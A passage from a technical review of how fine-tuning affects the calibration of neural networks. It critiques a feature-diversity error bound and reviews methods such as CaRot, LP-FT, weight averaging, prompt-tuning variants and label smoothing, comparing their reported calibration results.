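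This fails for other distributions. Let x₁ be standard Gaussian and x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2. The two features are uncorrelated and σ_min is 1, the best possible value, yet x₁ completely determines x₂. The additive function x₂ − (x₁² − 1)/√2 is zero on all such data but not on data where the features vary independently, so no finite factor bounds the disagreement.

### The assumptions and real networks

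The theorem inherits the assumptions of an additive predictor, matching marginals (each feature has the same distribution in ID and OOD data) and jointly Gaussian pairs of features. It also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the probability of each label for a given input is the same in both. Dong and Ma call their own assumptions "stylized". They prove their results for regression with squared error and leave classification as an open question.

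In a simulation by Dong and Ma where the correct answers came from an additive function, an additive model did much better on OOD data than a more flexible network. Their ID losses were about the same, 0.00100 for the additive model and 0.00105 for the network. On OOD data with matching marginals, the additive model's loss was 0.00118 and the network's was 0.01235, about ten times as high.

Oh and colleagues consider the theorem's additivity condition "naturally met" if the head is a linear classifier, as it usually is. That is true of the logits but not of the probabilities, which are what the theorem is about. With two answers, raising the difference between the logits from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.10. The effect of one feature on the probability therefore depends on the others. A linear predictor without a softmax does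 not fit the theorem either, because a non-constant linear function of Gaussian features has no upper or lower limit.

To support the Gaussian condition, they cite results showing that infinitely wide networks behave as Gaussian processes, and suggest that larger models will come closer to meeting it. Those results assume random weights and describe how the output for given inputs varies from one random network to another. The theorem instead requires the features of one trained network to have a Gaussian distribution across inputs. Neural collapse makes this less likely because it gathers features into separate clusters around a few class means, so the assumption is least plausible where the loss of diversity should be greatest.

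Oh and colleagues write that the marginal distributions of the ID and OOD features overlap, which is a weaker condition than being identical. For example, if one set of photographs is brighter on average than another, a feature's average can differ between the two sets while its distributions still overlap substantially.

The dropped-feature example does not meet the theorem's conditions either. While the network still has the feature that marks clear inputs, the share of clear inputs falls from 50% to 20%, so the marginals do not match. Once the feature is gone, the remaining features may have matching marginals, but the share of right answers given those features falls from 75% to 63%, so the distribution of labels given the features has changed. These changes matter because Oh and colleagues apply the theorem to the features of the last layer, not to the original images. The theorem therefore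 does not cover the most intuitive way for lost features to damage calibration.

### What the bound rules out

Both h and h₀ lie between 0 and 1, so the error on the left-hand side can never exceed 1. On the right, the singular values of d features with variance one average exactly 1. The smallest is therefore at most 1, and the diversity term is at least d:

| Features | Smallest singular value | Diversity term | Largest possible error |
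|---|---|---|---|
| 2, uncorrelated | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, with correlation 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |
| 512, uncorrelated | 1 | 512 | 1 |
| 512, one nearly redundant | 0.01 | 51,200 | 1 |

The base-size CLIP transformer that Oh and colleagues fine-tuned has 512 image features after its last projection. Even if these were perfectly uncorrelated, the theorem would only guarantee that the error, which always lies between 0 and 1, is below about 512. The inequality holds for any features and any probabilities, including those that violate every assumption, but it doesn't rule out any possible value of the error.

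A rise in the diversity term from 2 to 20 therefore does not show whether the calibration error has risen. This would be true even if the upper bound were tight, because an error can stay the same or fall while its upper bound rises.

One step of the proof loses most of the information. Dong and Ma limit the ratio of the OOD disagreement to the ID disagreement, but the theorem needs a limit on their difference. Oh and colleagues assume that the OOD error is the larger of the two and use the fact that, for positive numbers no greater than 1, the difference is never more than the ratio. This is correct, but the ratio can be far larger than the difference. In the example with two correlated features, the disagreements are 0.002 and 0.02, so the difference is 0.018 and the ratio is 10.

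An earlier step in the proof is wrong as written because it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not obey it. Under this inequality, the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. For the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add up to only 0.5. The argument is adapted from a paper that used absolute errors, which do obey the inequality. The theorem still holds because its right-hand side is so large, and additional constant factors would repair the proof.

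Keeping the ratio gives a more useful result. If h₀ is additive too, the inequality of Dong and Ma applies to h and h₀ directly:

ε_OOD(h) ≤ (d / σ_min) · ε_ID(h)

For the two correlated features, the bound limits the OOD error to 20 × 0.002 = 0.04, and the actual error is 0.02. Lower diversity raises the bound by a definite amount, and the error can reach the bound.

Diversity plays a different role in this version, because redundancy multiplies errors that the model already makes on ID data. A model without such errors would stay calibrated under the permitted shifts, however redundant its features were. The guarantee also remains weak for large networks. With 512 uncorrelated features, it is informative only if ε_ID is below 1/512, a typical gap of about 4.4 percentage points between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the smallest singular value were 0.01, the gap would have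 to be below about 0.44 points.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their appendix. They write that the bound "seems quite loose given the high dimensionality of modern machine learning setup". They also list conditions under which the two sides would approach each other, such as unlimited data and a classifier identical to the best joint one. The last condition is

ε_OOD = ε_ID² / (ε_ID − 1)

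where both errors measure disagreement with the best joint predictor. The right-hand side is negative for every ID error between 0 and 1, so no positive OOD error satisfies it. They defend the theorem by pointing to their experiments, which is a reasonable way to treat a bound whose main purpose is to suggest a method. The case for the third link then depends on those experiments, and the theorem adds little support of its own.

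### The test with 111 networks

The experiment closest to the theorem uses artificial data with two classes and 1,000 Gaussian input features, of which 800 carry information about the class and 200 are noise. Oh and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random. To create the OOD data, they shifted the means of 400 of the informative features and halved the scale of the other 400.

The experiment used 111 three-layer networks. Some were trained with no extra objective, and others with an orthogonality constraint, self-distillation, or both, each at several strengths. The orthogonality constraint pushes the columns of the last weight matrix towards unit length and right angles to one another. The table gives the best results for each group, averaged over three runs.

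| Training | Smallest singular value, ID | ECE, ID | Squared error, OOD | ECE, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra objective | 2.09 | 0.167 | 0.258 | 0.248 |
| Orthogonality constraint | 4.96 | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| Self-distillation | 3.14 | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.172 |
| Both | 6.60 | 0.139 | 0.188 | 0.160 |

The comparison between the last two rows supports the third link best. Adding the constraint to self-distillation more than doubled the smallest singular value and lowered the OOD ECE from 0.172 to 0.160. The ID ECE rose slightly, so better ID calibration cannot explain the OOD improvement. But self-distillation alone had a slightly lower OOD ECE than the constraint alone, even though its smallest singular value was much lower.

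The constraint may also have improved calibration more directly. In a three-layer network, the last weight matrix is normally the head. Keeping its columns near unit length limits the size of the logits, which lowers confidence even if the features stay the same. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of feature diversity.

The smallest singular value cannot exceed 1 after the features are scaled to variance one, yet the reported values run from 2.1 to 6.6. Oh and colleagues do not explain how they computed them. In a later analysis of CLIP, they use a product of standardized features without dividing it by the number of examples. If they did the same here, every value would be multiplied by that number, so with 1,000 examples, 2.09 would correspond to 0.00209. The order of the networks would still be right. But if they did not standardize the features, larger values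 could just mean features with greater variance, and the table would not measure diversity.

Across all 111 networks, they report strong correlations between the OOD errors and a score based on the theorem. The score averages a term for the smallest singular value and a term for the ID ECE, each standardized across the networks, so the two have equal weight. In the bound itself, the ID error would hardly matter, because with hundreds of features the diversity term would be in the hundreds or more and the ID error below 1. Networks with poor calibration on ID data tend to have poor calibration on OOD data too, so the ID half of the score could produce much of the correlation by itself.

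The simulated shift also breaks the assumption that each feature's marginal distribution stays the same. The theorem allows only the relations between features to change, but the shift changes the mean or scale of 800 of the 1,000 input features. The distributions of the features inside the network almost certainly change too.

No error can exceed the right-hand side of the theorem's bound, so the experiment could not have contradicted the theorem, although Oh and colleagues conclude that it "empirically holds". The experiment does provide evidence that, for one kind of shift, networks with a larger smallest singular value and better ID calibration tend to be better calibrated on OOD data. It does not establish whether the singular value causes any of this, a question their ImageNet experiments with CLIP address more directly.

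### From image classifiers to language models

Oh and colleagues tested only artificial data and models like CLIP, and suggested language models as a possible next step. In 2025, Huang and colleagues restated the theorem as Lemma 3.1 and applied it to a language model's features and next-token probabilities, treating the SFT data as ID and the benchmark as OOD.

The restated bound is no tighter. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is at most 2, while the diversity term for Gemma2-2B, with its 2,304 features, is at least 2,304.

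The restatement also makes Δ zero. Huang and colleagues use the same ideal parameters θ★ both as the calibrated reference and as the best compromise between ID and OOD data, so Δ measures the distance between a network and itself. In the original theorem, Δ covers the case in which no single predictor suits both kinds of data, which is a real possibility when one is a collection of conversations and the other a multiple-choice exam.

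The assumptions also become harder to meet. Matching marginals would require every feature to have the same distribution in the middle of a chat answer as at the end of an exam question. SFT trains probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while a multiple-choice test normalizes them over the candidate answers, so a model whose full-vocabulary probabilities are calibrated may still be miscalibrated on the test. For example, if a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, normalizing them raises the highest to 0.50.

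The lemma also describes a single model, whereas the claim is about a change from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. SFT may raise the diversity term of the bound, but it should also lower the first term by reducing the error on its own data. Lower diversity alone therefore does not imply a weaker guarantee. In the ratio version, for example, if SFT reduced ε_ID from 0.05 to 0.01 and halved the smallest singular value, the limit on the OOD error would fall by 60%.

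As evidence that fine-tuning reduces diversity, Huang and colleagues cite Mukhoti and colleagues on concept forgetting, Kumar and colleagues on feature distortion, and Huh and colleagues on the Platonic representation hypothesis. None of these three papers measures the smallest singular value, the only property of the features that appears in the lemma.

They also use the bound to explain why label smoothing helps. They show that training with label smoothing is equivalent to adding a prior that favors some outputs over others to the model's token probabilities. Citing work on a related kind of estimation, they infer that label smoothing "can in fact learn more diverse input features". However, a prior on output probabilities does not determine the features, since rescaling the head changes the probabilities but not the features.

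In their 2026 multilingual study, Huang and colleagues infer from the bound that less dependent features make it possible to minimize both calibration error and classification error, although lowering the bound does not guarantee a reduction in either. Their more cautious phrase, "hinting why", fits the evidence better than "justifying why", the phrase used in 2025.

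## What happens to calibration when features are diversified or preserved

If a loss of feature diversity causes overconfidence, a fine-tuning method that keeps features diverse should produce better-calibrated models. Methods that keep features close to their pretrained values should also help, provided the pretrained features are more diverse. Researchers have tried both approaches, but most of their methods also change something else, such as the training targets or the head. The most useful comparisons therefore change little besides the features.

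### CaRot

CaRot, short for calibrated robust fine-tuning, is the method that Oh and colleagues based on their error bound. It fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet with a loss that has three parts:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.2 · ‖WᵀW − I‖² + 1.5 · distillation loss

The contrastive loss has the same form as in CLIP's pretraining. Each training image is paired with a short text that names its class. The loss falls when the image's features are more similar to those of its own text than to those of the other texts in the batch, and the same applies from texts to images. The text features of the class names take the place of a separate head.

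The second part is the orthogonality penalty from the experiment with 111 networks. Here it acts on W, the last matrix of the image encoder, which produces the final image features. Two identical columns of W would produce two identical features, and the penalty discourages this. It does not remove redundancy from earlier layers. If two inputs to W are correlated, a W that passes them on unchanged incurs no penalty and leaves them correlated. Oh and colleagues therefore checked the image features and found that their smallest singular values were larger with the penalty than with the contrastive loss alone.

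The third part is self-distillation. The teacher starts as a copy of the pretrained CLIP model and moves towards the student every 500 training steps:

teacher weights ← α · teacher weights + (1 − α) · student weights

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for which text belongs to which image. Early in training, these soft targets are close to the pretrained model's predictions. The momentum α rises to 0.9, and training takes about 25,000 steps, enough for 50 teacher updates. The pretrained weights make up at most about 12% of the teacher after 20 updates and less than 1% at the end.

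Oh and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, with and without each part. The OOD columns are averages over five variants of ImageNet, which include sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs.

| Main loss | Added parts | ID accuracy | ID ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 81.53% | 0.0884 | 57.50% | 0.2186 |
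| Cross-entropy | Penalty | 81.45% | 0.0874 | 59.10% | 0.2051 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-distillation | 82.18% | 0.0601 | 60.73% | 0.1698 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 82.20% | 0.0634 | 60.11% | 0.1762 |
| Contrastive | None | 82.69% | 0.0635 | 59.40% | 0.1836 |
| Contrastive | Penalty | 82.51% | 0.0651 | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
| Contrastive | Self-distillation | 83.03% | 0.0523 | 62.28% | 0.0772 |
| Contrastive | Both | 83.13% | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |

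Self-distillation accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Without the penalty, it lowered OOD ECE by 22% with cross-entropy and by 58% with the contrastive loss. The penalty alone lowered it by 6% and 2%, respectively. Adding the penalty to self-distillation made OOD ECE slightly worse with both losses.

Even the 6% improvement may not come from lower confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. With cross-entropy, the penalty raised OOD accuracy by 1.60 percentage points but lowered OOD ECE by only 1.35 points. Assuming overconfidence in every bin, average confidence rose by 0.25 points, and calibration improved only because the model got more answers right.

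The penalty also helped when added to the contrastive loss and self-distillation, lowering ID ECE from 0.0523 to 0.0470 and raising OOD accuracy by 0.27 points. When added to cross-entropy and self-distillation, however, it raised ID ECE from 0.0601 to 0.0634 and lowered OOD accuracy by 0.62 points.

Varying the strength of each part leads to a similar conclusion. OOD ECE fell at every step, from 0.1803 to 0.0781, as the weight on self-distillation rose from 0 to 2. It stayed between 0.0772 and 0.0798 as the weight on the penalty rose from 0 to 1, and was lowest when that weight was 0.

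Oh and colleagues also tried a more direct version of the penalty, which adds the negative of the smallest singular value to the loss. This is the closest test of the term in their bound. With this penalty, OOD ECE was 0.0770 and OOD accuracy was 62.40%, compared with 0.0772 and 62.28% for the contrastive loss and self-distillation without any penalty.

Self-distillation could work partly by increasing feature diversity, since it raised the smallest singular value in the experiment with artificial data. But if diversity were the main reason it succeeded on ImageNet, raising diversity directly should have helped much more than it did.

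### LP-FT and weight averaging

LP-FT is a natural test of whether reducing feature distortion improves calibration, since Kumar and colleagues designed it to reduce distortion. Its effect on calibration depends on the network. Oh and colleagues compared it with other methods on three versions of CLIP, and the table gives the average OOD ECE for each. The zero-shot model is CLIP before any fine-tuning.

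| Method | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0736 | 0.0955 | 0.0711 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2186 | 0.2804 | 0.2036 |
| LP-FT | 0.1468 | 0.3274 | 0.2521 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.1836 | 0.2127 | 0.1470 |
| CaRot | 0.0791 | 0.1714 | 0.0737 |

LP-FT lowered OOD ECE by a third on ViT-B/16 but raised it by 17% on ResNet-50 and 24% on ViT-L/14. OOD accuracy also improved on ViT-B/16, from 57.50% to 59.92%, but fell from 41.97% to 41.62% on ResNet-50 and from 65.98% to 64.11% on ViT-L/14.

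These results show that LP-FT is not a reliable remedy for overconfidence. They are weaker evidence about distortion, because Oh and colleagues did not report how far the features moved. LP-FT may have reduced distortion less than usual in their experiments, because their ordinary fine-tuning starts with a head that already makes sensible predictions. That head is built from CLIP's text features for the class names, whereas the theory of Kumar and colleagues assumes a random or zero head. Linear probing can also increase the size of the head's weights, as Tomihari and Sato found for RoBERTa, which produces larger logits and higher confidence even if the features are well preserved.

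In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) also conclude that distortion alone does not explain how these methods differ in calibration and robustness. They point to simplicity bias as a second factor and propose changes to the probing stage that make the network rely less on simple features.

Weight averaging preserves the pretrained model more directly. After fine-tuning, one takes a weighted average of the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, a method known as WiSE-FT. Oh and colleagues chose the mixing proportion for each model by its ECE on ImageNet. The results for ViT-B/16 on OOD data were:

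| Fine-tuning method | ECE before averaging | ECE after averaging | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2186 | 0.1209 | 57.50% | 62.36% |
| LP-FT | 0.1468 | 0.1395 | 59.92% | 61.63% |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.1836 | 0.1530 | 59.40% | 63.42% |
| CaRot | 0.0791 | 0.0791 | 62.55% | 63.81% |

Averaging nearly halved the OOD ECE of the fully fine-tuned model. If that model was overconfident in every bin, about half of the improvement came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence. The gain was much smaller for LP-FT, and CaRot's ECE did not change.

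None of the averaged models was as well calibrated on OOD data as the zero-shot model, although all were more accurate. This is consistent with fine-tuning damaging something useful in the pretrained model, but it does not show that the damage is in the features, because averaging restores the head and the features together.

### Preserving the features of a language model

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) is the most direct study of feature preservation and calibration in language models. The researchers first tested RoBERTa-base's calibration on its pretraining task, filling in masked words. With 15% of the words masked, its ECE ranged from 0.027 to 0.075 across seven text collections. ECE rose only moderately when they masked half of the words, so the pretrained model was fairly well calibrated even on heavily damaged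 text.

They then fine-tuned it on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. As training went on, the model became more confident on every kind of input. After three passes through the training data, its average confidence was almost 100% on text from Wikipedia, which contains no question pairs and so has no right answer. This was higher than its confidence on real question pairs. In two-dimensional plots of the features, text from different sources became much harder to tell apart after fine-tuning, which may explain the high confidence. If the features no longer separate Wikipedia articles from question pairs, the head has no basis for lower confidence on the articles.

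He and colleagues compared seven ways to preserve the pretrained features:

- Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning leave the pretrained weights fixed and train a small number of additional ones.
- Pretrained weight decay penalizes changes to the weights, as L2-SP does.
- Mixout randomly resets weights to their pretrained values at each training step. The probability of a reset was 0.9.
- Joint learning continues to train the model to fill in masked words during fine-tuning. One version uses text from the new task. The other uses Wikipedia text and also distills the pretrained model's predictions.

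The experiments covered three tasks, each with an ID and an OOD dataset: natural language inference (SNLI and MNLI), paraphrase detection (QQP and TwitterPPDB) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence (SWAG and HellaSWAG). The last row of the table shows results for Mixup, which trains on blends of examples and their labels and does nothing to preserve pretrained features. These results come from an earlier paper with slightly different training settings.

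| Method | MNLI, OOD ECE | TwitterPPDB, OOD ECE | HellaSWAG, OOD ECE | SWAG, ID ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0406 | 0.1009 | 0.0880 | 0.0138 |
| Adapters | 0.0198 | 0.0984 | 0.1113 | 0.0325 |
| LoRA | 0.0170 | 0.0855 | 0.0438 | 0.0512 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.0153 | 0.0802 | 0.0576 | 0.0420 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 0.0087 | 0.0801 | 0.0821 | 0.0129 |
| Mixout | 0.0114 | 0.0575 | 0.0752 | 0.0078 |
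| Joint learning, task text | 0.0126 | 0.0649 | 0.0764 | 0.0091 |
| Joint learning, Wikipedia text | 0.0120 | 0.0127 | 0.0523 | 0.0194 |
| Mixup | 0.0137 | 0.0396 | 0.0186 | 0.0112 |

The methods that preserve features lowered OOD ECE in 20 of 21 cases, and they all improved ID calibration on SNLI and QQP. This is good evidence that staying close to the pretrained model helps. The more weight He and colleagues put on filling in masked words during joint learning, the closer the features stayed to their pretrained values and the lower ECE fell, until the added task began to harm accuracy.

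The features may not explain all of this. On SWAG, LoRA raised ID ECE from 0.0138 to 0.0512 while halving OOD ECE on HellaSWAG. Both changes are consistent with LoRA simply lowering confidence everywhere, which would make a model that was well calibrated on ID data underconfident there. LoRA also learned the task less well, with 80.0% accuracy on SWAG versus 84.0% for full fine-tuning. Mixup had a lower OOD ECE than most of the other methods on TwitterPPDB and the lowest in the table on HellaSWAG, so good calibration does not require deliberately preserving features.

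Joint learning also gives the model soft targets through distillation and penalizes the length of the feature vectors, a step He and colleagues liken to temperature scaling. They chose the method's settings using validation data from both the ID and OOD datasets, so its OOD results are somewhat optimistic.

Both versions of joint learning produced features that clearly distinguished Wikipedia text from question pairs, but the version trained on task text was much more confident on Wikipedia text than the version trained on Wikipedia. The same difference appeared on BookCorpus, a collection of books that neither version used in fine-tuning. Preserving a distinction in the features is therefore not enough, because the head must also learn to use that distinction to lower its confidence where appropriate.

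He et al. measured how far the features moved, but not their effective rank or smallest singular value. The study supports the idea that forgetting the pretrained model harms calibration, but it does not show whether a loss of diversity is the reason.

### Spreading apart the text features of CLIP

Another line of work deliberately spreads apart the feature vectors of classes rather than inputs. CLIP's logit for class k is 100 · cos(v, tₖ), where v is the image's feature vector and tₖ is the class's text feature vector. The text features therefore serve as the head's weight vectors. Changing the prompt, such as "a photo of a", changes the text features of every class.

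Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each test image, without a label. It makes several altered copies of the image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average prediction. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so overconfidence is a predictable side effect. On 11 image datasets, TPT raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 63.7% to 65.0%, but also raised ECE from 0.0443 to 0.116.

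In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested 80 hand-written prompts and compared those with similar accuracy. Prompts that spread the text features further apart had lower ECE. The average correlation between ECE and spread, measured as the average distance of the text features from their mean, was −0.76 for ViT-B/16 and −0.70 for ResNet-50. To reduce calibration error, C-TPT adds a term to the loss of TPT that increases this spread.

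Two later methods changed the measure of spread:

- Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, push the text features of every pair of classes towards a right angle, because features can be far from their mean and still be close to one another.
- Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, increase the angle between each class and its nearest neighbour. They point out that 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot all be at right angles in a space of 512 dimensions.

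The table gives average ECE on the 11 datasets and on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Method | 11 datasets, ViT-B/16 | 11 datasets, ResNet-50 | Shifted ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Shifted ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0443 | 0.0561 | 0.0504 | 0.0746 |
| TPT | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.167 |
| C-TPT | 0.0513 | 0.0620 | 0.0582 | 0.121 |
| O-TPT | 0.0423 | 0.0545 | 0.0488 | 0.0969 |
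| A-TPT | 0.0261 | 0.0292 | 0.0392 | 0.0782 |

Accuracy on the 11 datasets changed little, with 64.4% for O-TPT and 64.9% for A-TPT on ViT-B/16. The reductions in ECE were large, but most of them reversed increases that TPT had caused. C-TPT was still slightly worse calibrated than the zero-shot model. About half of A-TPT's calibration advantage over O-TPT on ViT-B/16 comes from one dataset of satellite images, EuroSAT, where ECE fell from 0.1298 to 0.0392.

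These methods leave the image encoder unchanged, so the smallest singular value and effective rank of the image features stay the same for any set of images. The large changes in ECE therefore come from the head. Since calibration can change a great deal without any change in feature diversity as defined here, these results are not evidence for the third link.

It is also unclear why spreading out the text features improves calibration. In theory, it should make the model more confident. With two classes, the difference between the logits is 100 · v · (t₁ − t₂), which tends to be larger when t₁ and t₂ are further apart. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, prove a general version of this. If image features are high-dimensional and equally likely to point in any direction, the expected entropy of the predictions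 falls roughly in proportion to the drop in the C-TPT and O-TPT penalties.

In *SoC*, Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) object that O-TPT separates the text features of classes that are similar in meaning. For example, annual crop land and permanent crop land are separate classes in EuroSAT. Their text features are similar for good reason, and the zero-shot model is suitably unsure which one an image shows. O-TPT pushes these features towards a right angle, which removes the uncertainty even when the answer is wrong. Among wrong answers on EuroSAT, O-TPT was overconfident when the two classes had similar text features to begin with.

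They support the objection with a lower bound on confidence. If μ is the highest cosine similarity between any two of K classes, then

confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−100 · (1 − μ)))

where 100 is CLIP's scaling factor. A lower μ raises the bound. Fillioux and colleagues state it for any image, but this cannot be right. An image that is equally similar to two classes always gets a confidence of 0.5 when there are no others, whereas the bound is above 0.5 whenever μ is below 1. The bound does hold when the image's features coincide with the text features of one class. The general point about confidence survives, because it follows from the formula for the logits.

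In SoC, the paper's own method, the force pushing two classes apart stops growing once their similarity passes a threshold, so closely related classes stay relatively close. Its reported calibration is better than that of earlier methods that push classes toward right angles, which suggests that spreading classes further apart does not always improve calibration.

Underconfidence could explain the correlation that Yoon and colleagues found. ECE counts both overconfidence and underconfidence as error, so a prompt with tightly clustered text features could have a high ECE because the model's confidence is too low. Spreading the text features would then correct the error by raising confidence. For example, Ahamed and colleagues tested CLIP ResNet-50 on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. With the prompt "a", the average angle between a class and its nearest neighbour was about 37 degrees,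 and ECE was 0.0566. With "the nearest shape in this image is", the angle was about 26 degrees and ECE was 0.1084. These figures do not show whether the second prompt made the model overconfident or underconfident.

Underconfidence would not explain why the same penalties reduce the overconfidence that TPT causes. The penalties depend only on the class names and the prompt, and TPT returns to the same starting prompt for every image, so with a single gradient step the penalty shifts the prompt by the same amount each time. This is equivalent to starting from a different prompt while still computing the gradient of the entropy at the original one. Jang and colleagues argue that this leads to prompts in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the prompt have little effect on the loss, and that this flatness improves calibration.

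To test this, they trained a starting prompt whose text features stay close to those of "a photo of a" and change little under small random disturbances. Neither requirement spreads the text features apart. On ten datasets, ordinary TPT from this prompt had an average ECE of 0.0413, compared with 0.0446 for O-TPT and 0.1167 for TPT from the usual prompt. Its accuracy was 65.4%, against 64.1% for O-TPT. O-TPT still had the lower ECE on six of the ten datasets, and its average was higher only because of EuroSAT, as before. The experiment shows that test-time tuning can be well calibrated without a term that spreads the classes apart, although flatness may not be the only reason.

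Other work tries to preserve the features' original spread. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies prompts learned from labelled examples, adds a loss that matches the mean and variance of the tuned text features to those of the unchanged CLIP model. Together with a second term that keeps the gaps between logits large and even, this lowered ECE across seven prompt-tuning methods and 11 datasets, including on classes absent from the training data.

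### Label smoothing and the shape of the features

Label smoothing is a useful test of the third link because it often improves calibration, but researchers disagree about its effect on features. Müller and colleagues found that it clusters features more tightly, whereas Huang and colleagues argue that it makes them more diverse.

Müller and colleagues plotted the last-layer features of image classifiers on a plane defined by three classes. With ordinary targets, the examples of each class formed broad clusters. With label smoothing, the clusters were tight and evenly separated, and the networks were better calibrated. But these networks were worse teachers for distillation, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a loss of information about how one example resembles examples of other classes.

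The clusters tighten because the loss sets a fixed target for the gaps between logits. In the earlier example with four answers, the loss is lowest when the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6. This target is the same for every example of a class, so a typical dog and an ambiguous one should produce the same gaps. If they do, their features can differ only in ways that do not affect those gaps. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target, because a larger gap always lowers the loss further.

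Tighter clusters usually mean a lower effective rank. In the earlier example with 768 features and ten classes, reducing the share of variance within classes from 50% to 10% lowered the effective rank from about 161 to 19. If label smoothing also lowers the effective rank, it improves calibration while reducing feature diversity, contrary to the third link. The conflict is only partial, because Müller and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary test data, while the third link concerns data unlike the training data.

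Huang and colleagues prove that label smoothing acts as a prior on the output probabilities, and infer from this that it increases feature diversity. To get from probabilities to features, they rely on Łukasz Rajkowski's result that estimation with a prior can make individual samples more separable and diverse. That result assumes normally distributed samples. They also cite work that extends it to transformers.

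The proof assumes that the prior is the same for every input. Such a prior contains no information about how inputs differ, so it does not push the network to represent them differently. It favours less extreme probabilities for all inputs.

Both descriptions could be correct if "diverse" means that classes are far apart. Label smoothing may well produce tight clusters with wide gaps between them, which are easy to separate. But the bound of Oh and colleagues depends on the smallest singular value of the features. Moving a few classes further apart does not raise that value, and it falls when the variance within classes shrinks relative to the variance between them.

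The plots by Müller and colleagues are the more direct evidence because they show the features themselves, but they cover only three classes at a time in image classifiers. One could settle the question for language models by fine-tuning the same model with and without label smoothing and comparing the singular values of its features on ID and OOD inputs.

Existing comparisons of calibration are less decisive because they do not include singular values. Oh and colleagues found that adding the orthogonality penalty to CLIP fine-tuning with the contrastive loss lowered OOD ECE by only 0.0033. Adding label smoothing as well lowered it from 0.1803 to 0.1262, while OOD accuracy barely changed, from 59.51% to 59.60%. Replacing label smoothing with self-distillation lowered OOD ECE much further, to 0.0791, and raised OOD accuracy to 62.55%. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to self-distillation's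 targets, which vary from image to image.

In the RoBERTa experiments of He and colleagues, the effect of label smoothing depended on the task. Adding label smoothing to joint learning on Wikipedia text lowered OOD ECE on HellaSWAG from 0.0523 to 0.0162, but raised it from 0.0120 to 0.0190 on MNLI and from 0.0127 to 0.0221 on TwitterPPDB. Because label smoothing lowers confidence, it can make a model underconfident if the model is already close to calibrated.

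## Causes of overconfidence that leave feature diversity unchanged

In Oh and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, changing the training targets improved calibration far more than raising the smallest singular value did. This result fits a simpler explanation of overconfidence, which is that the logits may become too large for the model's accuracy while the features keep all their diversity.

### A calibrated model with one feature

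A model with low feature diversity can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a binary classifier has a single feature z, and the true probability of a positive label is sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A head with weight 1 outputs exactly this probability. So does a network with 100 identical copies of z and a head weight of 0.01 on each, even though its feature matrix has a smallest singular value of 0 and an effective rank of 1, the lowest values these measures can take.

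Miscalibration can also occur without a loss of feature diversity. Tripling the head weight in the one-feature model does not change the feature's value for any input, so no measure of diversity can change. At z = 1, the predicted probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95, but only 73% of the labels there are positive. If z has a standard normal distribution, accuracy stays at about 67%, average confidence rises from 67% to 84%, and the ECE rises from 0 to about 0.16.

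The example only shows what is possible. It becomes a rival explanation if training really does enlarge the logits in this way.

### Why confidence rises after accuracy has stopped

With two possible answers, let m be the margin, the right answer's logit minus the other one. The cross-entropy loss on that example is ln(1 + exp(−m)):

| Margin | Confidence in the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
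| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the head by any number above 1 widens all the margins and lowers the training loss. The loss reaches zero only at an infinite margin, so further scaling always lowers it.

On new data, the same growth eventually raises the loss because some of the answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of its test answers right and gives every answer the same margin. The test loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the margin is 1.39 and the confidence is 0.80. At a margin of 4, accuracy is still 80%, but the confidence is 0.98 and the test loss is 0.82.

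Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in 2017 in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test loss dropped sharply. The test loss then rose for the rest of training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had overfitted in its probabilities but not in its predicted classes.

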